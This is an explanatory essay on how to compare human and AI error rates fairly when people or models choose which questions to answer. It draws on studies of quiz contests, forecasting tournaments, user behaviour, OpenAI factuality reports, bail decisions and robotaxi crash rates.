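None of these tests shows how well the experts and models could tell which of their answers were right. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University that examined something close to this. People and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn pictures in a game like Pictionary. Before each task they estimated how well they would do, and afterwards how well they had done.

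People and chatbots had broadly similar success rates, and both were overconfident before the task. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15 and then guesses 16. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more confident, even when they had done badly.

In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 on average, about as many as people did. The chatbots therefore differed widely, which the average for all of them doesn't show. These models are also now old.

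The study measured estimates of a total score, but deciding whether to decline a question requires judging the individual answer. Someone could know that they got 15 out of 20 right without knowing which 15. Even so, a system that estimated it got 14 drawings right when it got one right would probably not have withheld many of its wrong answers if it had been allowed to.

The choice of tasks matters here too. Danny Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, pointed out that if they had asked for the population of London, the chatbot would have searched the web, given a perfect answer and been rightly confident in it. The researchers chose tasks involving future events and ambiguous drawings because such tasks expose poor self-knowledge. The result shows that the chatbots could be badly wrong about their own performance, but not how often this happens with the questions people usually ask them.

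### How much reports disclose

Readers can correct for these differences only if a report describes how the people were tested, and many reports don't. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. They found that 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and 21 gave both. One report stated a time limit for its participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

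Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten of the benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and tested 120 people and 20 models on them. People got 67 percent right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81 percent when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people under the first conditions, but only six did under the second.

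People and models can receive different information even when they are given the same question. The V* benchmark asks about small details in large images. Its published human score is 99 percent, but people in the new study got at most 61 percent right. They saw each image at a fixed size, no more than 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in, so many of their errors may have been about details they couldn't see. The models correctly answered many of the questions that people missed, and a reader who knew only the scores might have credited the models with better reasoning.

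In *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons. To improve reporting, they published a checklist for researchers who collect baselines. Their work also covers a common problem in which companies may claim that a new model is "above human average" without defining whose average they mean.

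McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a report with a human baseline should describe who took part, how the researchers recruited them and obtained their answers, what the scores were, and how the human test differed from the model's. A report without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report could meet it and still describe an unfair comparison.

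Neither the audit of image benchmarks nor STREAM's summary checklist has a separate entry for how researchers assigned questions to people or whether people could skip them. The audit therefore can't show how often reports disclose either. A company following STREAM might mention both under differences between the human and model tests, but could easily overlook them there.

EvoBrowseComp shows why skipped questions should be listed separately. Its results list 22 percent of questions as solved and 78 percent as given up, which add up to 100 percent without any wrong answers. Either the six searchers never submitted a wrong answer in 600 attempts, or the researchers counted wrong answers under one of those two headings.

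## Quiz and forecasting contests with voluntary answers

In many contests, players decide when to answer and are penalised for wrong answers. Organisers therefore record who answered what, and have had to find ways to rank players who answered different questions.

### Watson and the Jeopardy! champions

In the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value, while a wrong one loses the same amount and lets the other two try to answer. IBM built Watson to play the show, and in February 2011 it beat the former champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on television.

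The match was weak evidence about error rates. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) had warned in *Building Watson* that one or two games are too few to measure how well a system answers questions, and that winnings depend heavily on a few large bets. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound.

Watson's builders relied on a chart of precision against the share of clues answered, with a point for the winner of each of nearly 2,000 past games. Most winners answered roughly 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ferrucci later said that a typical winner answered 47 percent of the clues and got 90 percent of them right (Computing Community Consortium, 2011). Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent on average and got 92 percent of them right.

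The chart shows Watson as a curve because its builders could vary the confidence threshold for answering. The error rates below are calculated from the published figures. The last row is a rough estimate based on a remark about Watson's accuracy when it answered every clue.

| | Coverage | Error per answer given | Error per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical winner | 47% | 10% | 5% |
| Ken Jennings | 62% | 8% | 5% |
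| Watson, 2010 | 70% | 15% | 11% |
| Watson, answering everything | 100% | about 30% | about 30% |

Watson's builders compared it with the champions at the share of questions the champions answered, where Watson's curve passed through the cloud of points for human winners. Comparing Watson's 30 percent error rate with the typical winner's 10 percent would have made Watson look three times as error-prone.

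This comparison was much fairer, but coverage was still measured differently for Watson and the champions. Watson's curve came from tests with no rivals, while a champion's point includes only the clues on which that person buzzed in first, so a clue the champion knew but lost to a faster rival doesn't count as answered.

Suppose a quiz champion would attempt 75 of 100 clues and get 66 of them right, or 88 percent. Rivals answer first on a roughly random 25 of those 75, so the champion answers 50 and still gets about 88 percent right. Without rivals, the champion could have answered only the 50 clues they felt surest of, and might have got 96 percent right. A machine with 90 percent precision at 50 percent coverage would look better than this champion on a chart of precision against coverage, although it would do worse if both could choose which clues to answer.

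The chart is also biased in the champions' favour, because it includes only the games they won and leaves out those in which they played badly and lost.

### Quiz bowl players and models on one scale

Quiz bowl is a competition for American school and university teams. Each question has several sentences of clues, ordered from hardest to easiest, and a player can interrupt at any point to answer. Players therefore decide with each new clue whether to answer or wait.

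Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, compared 155 players from Protobowl, an online practice site, with about 70 AI systems. They turned each question into several test items, one with the first clue alone, one with the first two clues, and so on, for a total of 3,042. They then fitted a statistical model called CAIMIRA, a form of item response theory that gives each player or system five skills instead of one overall ability. The chance of a right answer is

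P(right) = e^x / (1 + e^x), where x = r₁(s₁ − d₁) + … + r₅(s₅ − d₅).

Here s is the player's level on a skill, d is the question's difficulty on that skill, and r is how much that skill matters for the question. The five r values add up to 1. CAIMIRA estimates d and r from the text of the question and its answer, so it can estimate them for a new question before anyone has tried it.

Suppose a question depends 70 percent on interpreting indirect descriptions, with a difficulty of 1, and 30 percent on knowing historical events, with a difficulty of 0. A person with skills of 2 and 0 has a 67 percent chance of answering correctly, and an AI system with skills of 0 and 2 has a 48 percent chance. Swapping the two weights lowers the person's chance to 57 percent and raises the system's to 75 percent. Which of them makes fewer errors therefore depends on the mix of questions.

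The study's results show this pattern. The hardest group of items described their answers indirectly, mostly in a single clue.

| | Error rate, all items | Error rate, hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | 15.8% | 23.8% |
| Fifteen players pooled | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.1% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 23.8% |

GPT-4o made about a quarter as many errors as a single player overall but the same number on the hardest group. GPT-4 Turbo did better than a single player overall but much worse on the hardest group.

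The human figures are less reliable than they look. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so Gor and colleagues combined people of similar skill into artificial players, using each group's majority vote as its answer. The single-player figures come from only five people.

The researchers also filled in missing answers. They assumed that a player who was right after the third clue would also have been right after the fourth and fifth, and that a player who was wrong after the third would also have been wrong after the first and second. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither covers the early clues on which a player sensibly waited before answering correctly.

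Suppose ten people play a question with five clues. Two answer correctly after the first clue, two answer wrongly after the third, and six wait and answer correctly after the fourth. Under these rules, the record for the first clue contains two right answers and two wrong ones, an error rate of 50 percent. The six who waited are not counted, presumably because they didn't know the answer yet. If everyone had to answer after the first clue, the error rate might have been 80 percent.

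The AI systems had to answer every item, including those with only one clue, so the human error rates on the hardest group are probably too low. The comparison may also be biased in the models' favor, because the quiz questions had been public since 2011 and may have been in the models' training data. Gor and colleagues give this as a reason not to call the models' near-perfect scores superhuman.

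### When each side interrupts

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) later collected the missing early guesses. The researchers commissioned 243 new quiz bowl questions and held 93 live matches among 17 experienced human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. Of these matches, 55 were between people and models. In an example from the study, a right answer earned 10 points and an early wrong one lost 5, so on points alone an early answer was worth giving if it was more than 33 percent likely to be right. A wrong answer also let the other team hear the remaining clues without having to hurry.

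In the live matches, the rate of correct interruptions by the top quarter of human teams peaked at more than twice the best model's. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers substantially more often than people did, especially early in a question.

Separately, fifteen players answered 35 to 40 questions each, guessing after every clue and saying whether they would have interrupted. Like the Haifa experiments, this separates what people know from how well they choose when to answer. For most of each question, the best models' guesses were more accurate than those of the bottom three-quarters of players. But when people had the right answer, they were more than 50 percent likely to interrupt on most questions, while the models stayed below 45 percent. People were also typically less likely to interrupt when their guess was wrong.

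The comparison therefore depends on whether players have to answer. The best models knew more than most players, but the players were better at deciding when to answer. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging their own knowledge.

However, the models' bad judgment about when to answer was partly due to a threshold the researchers chose. A model interrupted when its confidence passed this fixed threshold, which they had set using older, easier questions. The new questions were written to mislead models. Their writers could see GPT-3.5's guess after each sentence and were told to keep it wrong until near the end. A threshold that worked well on ordinary questions would let through too many wrong answers on these, much as people answer too readily when a question invites a common misconception.

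The results also vary with the measure. When Sung and colleagues compared the numbers of right and wrong interruptions, GPT-4o did slightly better than people in every subject and GPT-4 did worse in every subject. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

### Scoring forecasters who pick their questions

Forecasting contests ask for a probability instead of a single answer, so organisers need a different measure of error. The best known is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is

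(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

An average Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster chose. Suppose an event has a true probability q and the forecaster gives exactly that probability. The expected score is

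q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

A forecaster who knows the true probability of each event has an expected Brier score of 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event that is 95 percent likely. Two such forecasters can therefore have average scores that differ by a factor of about five, just because one prefers questions with almost certain answers.

One remedy is to compare each forecaster with others on the same question, as the forecasting website Metaculus does with its *peer score*. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, subtracts the average of everyone else's logarithms on that question, and multiplies the result by 100. If three people give an event probabilities of 80, 60 and 50 percent and it happens, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The scores on any question add up to zero,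 so nobody gains just by choosing an easy one. Metaculus describes the peer score as a natural way to compare people who may not answer the same questions.

A peer score still depends on who else answers. If a hard question attracts only strong forecasters, a good forecaster may get a lower peer score on it than a mediocre one gets on a question answered mostly by beginners. Peer scoring also doesn't remove the incentive to choose questions. Another method, used by the website Good Judgment Open, compares a forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's. *Scoring Rules* points out that this encourages people to forecast only where they think they know more than the crowd.

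Metaculus tries to counter this by ranking tournament entrants on the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. A skipped question counts the same as matching the average of the other entrants, so a strong forecaster gives up points by skipping. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total, so an entrant with twice another's total gets four times the money. An entrant who expects to do worse than the others on a question can still gain by skipping it.

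On Metaculus, "coverage" means the share of a question's lifetime during which someone had a forecast in place, not the share of questions they answered. The score is zero for the period before the first forecast, so someone who joins halfway through and scores 20 from then on ends up with 10 for the question.

Adding up scores reduces the advantage of picking a few lucky questions, but it also makes the result depend partly on how many questions each forecaster answers. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines, a bot that used Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, or in about the top 3 percent. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone ahead of it was therefore in that group, and it ranked in the group's lower half. Many of the people it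 beat may have answered too few questions to build up a high total.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments avoid most of these difficulties by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals and many bots forecast 99 questions, on subjects such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on other questions. Choosing them by their results on the same 99 would have favoured bots that got lucky on them.

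*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too small a lead to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been much larger a year earlier.

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
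| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

These scores work like a peer score with a single opponent. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 20 points means the professionals typically gave about 22 percent more probability to what happened, and a gap of 0.26 points means about 0.3 percent more.

A statistical tie doesn't show that the two sides are equally good. In the spring round, the results were compatible with anything from a lead of about 5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 2 for the bots. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

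The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that round, compared with nine in the spring.

Skipping can affect individual rankings even when the questions are shared. On the spring questions, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 and ranked 15th by total score. By average score, it would have been fifth among the 20 leading entrants. Its high average may reflect skill, or it may have skipped questions on which it would have done badly. Metaculus prefers totals because an average over a few questions can easily be high by luck.

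FutureEval provides strong evidence that the best bots had nearly caught up with an elite group of people on questions that resolve within a few months. It doesn't measure how ordinary people would do, or how either group would do on questions about the distant future.

### Adjusting for questions that only one side answered

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has a harder problem. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, but the two groups have mostly answered different questions. ForecastBench therefore treats each Brier score as the sum of an effect for the forecaster and an effect for the question, plus an unexplained remainder:

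score = forecaster effect + question effect + remainder.

The forecaster effect measures skill, and the question effect measures difficulty. As in exam research, the two can be separated only if some questions have answers from more than one forecaster.

In an invented example with three questions, a person answers the first two and a model answers the last two. The scores in brackets are estimates for the question each didn't answer.

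| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.05 | 0.20 | (0.36) | 0.125 | 0.203 |
| Model | (0.03) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.260 | 0.183 |

The person's raw average is less than half the model's. On question 2, the only one they both answered, the model's score is 0.02 better. The method assumes that this difference in skill is the same on every question, so it estimates that the model would have scored 0.03 on question 1 and the person 0.36 on question 3, which puts the model ahead after the adjustment.

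That conclusion depends entirely on question 2. The person gave the event a probability of about 55 percent, the model gave it about 58 percent, and it happened. If it hadn't, their scores would have been about 0.31 and 0.33, and the adjustment would have put the person ahead. Such luck mostly averages out over hundreds of shared questions, but with only a few, the adjustment can look precise even though it is based on very little evidence.

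Even with many shared questions, the method can fail if people choose questions based on private knowledge. Suppose a shipping analyst's Brier scores are 0.10 better than average on shipping questions and 0.05 worse on everything else, and the analyst answers only shipping questions. Other forecasters' answers show how hard those questions are, so the method correctly measures the analyst's 0.10 advantage on them, but it applies the same advantage to all other subjects. If shipping makes up a tenth of the question pool, the analyst would be 0.035 worse than average on the whole pool. The peer score has the same weakness because it also compares the analyst with others only on the questions the analyst chose.

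Time is a more obvious problem for ForecastBench. The superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems requires a chain of forecasters who answered overlapping sets of questions. If one link is an older model whose scores get worse because its knowledge is out of date, the method may overestimate how hard the newer questions are. New systems would then get too much credit compared with the superforecasters.

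In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. In preliminary results on questions generated from data such as share prices, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

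The institute describes the comparison as an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and considers the results more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that another round like the last would only "reset the clock" on a fundamental flaw. The company also cites the professionals' large leads in Metaculus' tournaments, but those leads had almost disappeared by 2026. FutureEval's shared questions are better evidence than ForecastBench's adjusted scores, and they also point to near parity, though with a different group of experts.

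### A model that forecast selectively

In an earlier study, the model, rather than the human forecasters, could choose which questions to answer. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a system that searched the news and used language models to make forecasts. On more than 900 questions from forecasting platforms, its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd of human forecasters.

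The researchers then considered only forecasts made under favourable conditions, such as when the crowd was unsure, the question was at an early stage and the search had found enough relevant articles. With this selection, the system roughly matched the crowd or did slightly better.

The researchers selected questions on which the crowd was unsure, with a forecast between 30 and 70 percent, and this made it much easier for the system to catch up with the crowd. If such forecasts are well calibrated, their expected Brier scores are between 0.21 and 0.25. A system that always forecast 50 percent would score 0.25, at most 0.04 worse. The selection excluded questions on which the crowd was confident and right, where its advantage was largest.

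The result suggests when such a system might be worth consulting, but it doesn't show that the system forecast as well as people in general. Even in the comparison on all the questions, the crowd's forecast on each question came from people who had chosen to answer it, while the system had to answer every question.

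## Error records from everyday use

Everyday use leaves a less complete record of errors than a forecasting contest, where someone writes down every question and later settles it. Users decide what to ask a model, institutions decide which cases people handle, and often nobody finds out whether a particular answer or decision was wrong.

### What users bring to a model

A business owner who sees a language model summarise a meeting well may let it answer customers' emails too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this kind of inference and how it affects a model's record. On a fixed test, a model f has an accuracy of

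Σ p(x) t(x),

where t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and p(x) is the weight of that question in the test. In use, its accuracy is

Σ h(x | f) t(x),

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among those people bring to that model. The weights p are the same for every model, but h can differ because people form a view of each model and choose their questions accordingly.

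A better model can therefore have a worse record. In an example from the study, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Users correctly conclude that the first can do only arithmetic, but assume that the second can do all three. If they ask each model ten questions of every kind they think it can answer, the first gets all 10 right and the second gets 20 of 30 right, an error rate of 33 percent. On a fixed test of all 30 questions, the second would still get 33 percent wrong, but the first would get 67 percent wrong.

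Vafa and colleagues prove that when one model answers every question another can, some pattern of use can still reverse their ranking in this way, provided that neither model gets every question right or every question wrong. The proof doesn't show how often real users behave like that. To learn how people generalise from one answer to another, the researchers ran an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

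For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and later used it to predict reactions to new pairs. BERT predicted a change of mind 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour did little to raise people's confidence in the model's knowledge of chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to change it.

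The researchers then scored eight models on how well these predicted beliefs matched what each model got right. They varied how much wrong answers counted. This is equivalent to varying the answering threshold derived earlier, except that here the user applies the threshold to the model. At a threshold of 50 percent, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At 99 percent, it had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

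The evidence for that reversal is weak. At the 99 percent threshold, the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions a model got wrong, so GPT-4 gains little from having fewer wrong answers. The best and worst scores differ by about one percentage point and come from 500 sampled pairs, with BERT's predictions used in place of people's beliefs. The participants judged hypothetical models, so the survey didn't record which questions they would have asked in practice.

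For a comparison with people, the more useful finding is that users have regular habits for inferring what a model can do, and the model may not fit them. We use similar habits to judge each other's expertise, and they probably work better for people. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can nearly always do single-variable calculus, because they learned it first. Choosing the right person for a question may therefore lower human error more than choosing which questions to ask a model lowers the model's error.

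### Easy questions and missing abstentions

If models reliably got easy questions right, users could avoid most errors by asking only those. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether models are this reliable. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, and compared the results with human judgments of difficulty.

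Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models on average. But even the larger, more heavily trained models made mistakes on easy questions, so a user could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. These models also declined far fewer questions than earlier ones. They answered some of the additional questions correctly, but often gave plausible wrong answers where an earlier model would have declined.

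People who checked language models' answers frequently accepted wrong ones. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, said that user supervision was not the solution because people rely too much on models. Any error record that depends on complaints leaves out the errors users failed to notice.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because the strongest model it tested was GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models, but they call these examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures can't give a failure rate. Some newer models have reversed the trend in abstention. For example, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined far more of the SimpleQA questions than the older o4-mini. Models still make mistakes on easy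 questions, as the results from Humanity's First Exam show.

### Factual errors on real prompts

AI companies can sample the questions their users ask. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it counted factual errors in replies to prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

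| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

On SimpleQA, by contrast, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 44 percent of the questions when Kalai and colleagues tested it without stating a scoring rule. That is about ten times the share of incorrect claims in the first row. Both figures can be right, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard and the model had to answer them from memory, while ChatGPT users ask about all sorts of things and the model could look up answers.

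The two figures also measure different things. A SimpleQA question requires one particular fact as its answer. A ChatGPT reply contains seven or eight claims on average, and the model chose most of them itself, much as a person does in conversation. A model can lower its share of incorrect claims by adding safe ones. If a reply makes five claims and one is wrong, the rate is 20 percent. Adding fifteen uncontroversial claims lowers the rate to 5 percent, but the reader still gets the same wrong statement.

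Even for one model, such figures can change a lot between reports. AIGazine reported results from the system card (the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model) for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8 percent of its responses contained a major error. In the same comparison, GPT-5 Thinking's rates were 1.1 and 7.3 percent, compared with 4.5 and 4.8 percent in August. Its rate of incorrect claims had fallen by three-quarters while its rate of responses with a major error had risen by half, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the prompts or the marking.

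In August 2026 OpenAI tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on three sets of prompts. The main set represents "factuality-heavy" ChatGPT conversations, so it presumably leaves out requests such as rewording an email. The second contains conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets, while Luna's were roughly 30 percent lower on the first two and over 60 percent lower on the third. OpenAI warns in the models' card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that the rates do not reflect how common errors are in production.

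A relative reduction in errors doesn't show how often a model is wrong. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sol gave 68 percent fewer responses with a factual error on financial, medical and legal prompts. That could mean a fall from 50 percent of responses to 16 percent, or from 5 percent to 1.6 percent.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported hallucination results only for conversations that users had flagged, where OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this selects questions that earlier models got wrong. It also selects errors that users noticed, so an invented citation that nobody checks won't enter the set. The test is useful for checking whether OpenAI has fixed known mistakes, and the company also measured whether Astra repeated the specific error each user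 had reported. But the results are a poor estimate of how often the model is wrong in ordinary use.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the Astra card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations. In these tests OpenAI compared its models only with each other. Anyone measuring a human error rate would need people with web access to answer a sample of the same prompts, and a marker to check their claims in the same way. They would also have to decide whether to give a medical prompt to a doctor or to whoever was available.

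### Bail decisions with missing outcomes

For many human decisions, the record shows whether the person was wrong only if they decided one way. A judge who releases a defendant before trial learns whether the defendant comes back to court. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have come back. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem. The "label" is the known outcome, and the decision-maker's choices determine which cases have one.

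Suppose judges tend to release young defendants who have a relative in court and jail those who don't, and the relative's presence isn't in the file. Most of those released will return to court. An algorithm trained on their files may predict that young defendants in general are safe to release, and a test on other released defendants would seem to confirm it. The mistake would show only if courts began using the algorithm to release the people judges had been jailing.

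Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using about 550,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. They released about 74 percent of defendants, and about 15 percent of those failed to appear. By the worst-case bounds explained earlier, between 11 and 38 percent of all defendants would have failed to appear if judges had released everyone.

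The researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Some of their evidence against the judges doesn't depend on missing outcomes. The judges released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of these released defendants failed to appear.

To compare the algorithm with judges more generally, the researchers used differences in how strict judges are. If two judges get similar cases, the lenient one releases some of the kinds of people the strict one jails, and the records show whether they appeared in court. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but jailing a released defendant who failed to appear would have prevented that failure. The researchers can therefore have the algorithm choose additional people to jail from those the lenient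 judge released, and count the failures this would have prevented.

Here is an invented example in which each judge gets 100 similar defendants.

| | Jailed | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 25 | 75 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 25 | 75 | 8 |

The strict judge jails 15 more people than the lenient judge and prevents 6 failures to appear. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and jails the 15 riskiest. According to court records, 10 of those 15 failed to appear, so 8 failures remain. The strict judge and the algorithm have each jailed 25 people, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

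In the New York data, the algorithm could have matched the stricter judges' reduction in failures while jailing about half as many additional people. The study's best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. It could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without more failures. But this algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's behaviour by assuming they would act like released defendants with similar records. The comparison of strict and lenient judges was designed to avoid that assumption.

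The comparison between judges assumes that their caseloads are similar. The researchers tried to ensure this by comparing judges who worked in the same borough, in the same month and on the same day of the week. If lawyers could steer sympathetic clients to a lenient judge, that judge's released defendants would be unusually safe, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the effect of the steering to the algorithm.

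The last row of the table also combines the decisions of a lenient judge and an algorithm. The judge has already jailed 10 people, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that wasn't available to the algorithm. If lenient judges are better than strict ones at using such information, part of the algorithm's apparent advantage is due to those judges. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using an algorithm to pick additional people to jail than for replacing the judge.

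Even the most lenient judges jail some defendants, about one in six in New York, and the method provides no evidence about them. The method also depends on what counts as an error. A judge might knowingly accept a higher risk that a defendant will miss a court date because, if jailed, the defendant would lose a job or leave children without a parent. The researchers checked whether their algorithm would increase other kinds of crime and found that it could reduce those too, but court records contain no measure of what happens to a family.

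Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer applied a similar idea to hospitals in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022). A test for a blocked heart artery reveals a doctor's mistake only in patients who get it, so they compared emergency shifts where doctors tested more patients with shifts where doctors tested fewer. They found that doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and failed to test many at high risk.

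The same approach could work for questions. If customers reach pharmacists more or less at random, and some pharmacists answer more questions than others, the answers from those pharmacists show how well pharmacists do on questions that more cautious colleagues decline. A researcher could then compare a model with pharmacists on a wider range of questions than the cautious pharmacists answer. The records would still provide no evidence about questions that every pharmacist declines.

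### Cars on matched roads

Driverless cars handle a narrower range of situations than human drivers do. People drive almost everywhere and in almost all weather, while a robotaxi company chooses the cities, streets and conditions in which its cars run. Comparing its crashes per mile with those of all American drivers would mix the difference between drivers with the difference between places such as central San Francisco and a highway in Kansas.

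Researchers therefore reweight the human record to match where the cars drive. Suppose a city has two districts. Human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles in the suburbs and 4 downtown.

| | Suburban miles | Downtown miles | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 million | 10 million | 130 | 1.3 |
| Robotaxis | 2 million | 8 million | 15 | 1.5 |
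| People, reweighted to robotaxi miles | 20% | 80% | n/a | 3.4 |

The robotaxis' crash rate is 15 percent higher than people's rate across the whole city. But if people drove 20 percent of their miles in the suburbs and 80 percent downtown, they would have 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 crashes per million miles. The robotaxis' rate is 56 percent lower than that. This is the decomposition from the earlier section, with districts in place of easy and hard questions.

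Yin-Hsiu Chen and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, published such a method in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). They divided each county into small areas, calculated a human crash rate for each, and weighted the areas by Waymo's own mileage. In San Francisco, this raised the human crash rate by 10 to 47 percent compared with the county average, depending on crash severity. Waymo's cars drove disproportionately in places where people crash more often, so comparing them with the county average was biased against Waymo. For San Francisco, the researchers could also match the time of day, which changed the human rate by −2 to +16 percent.

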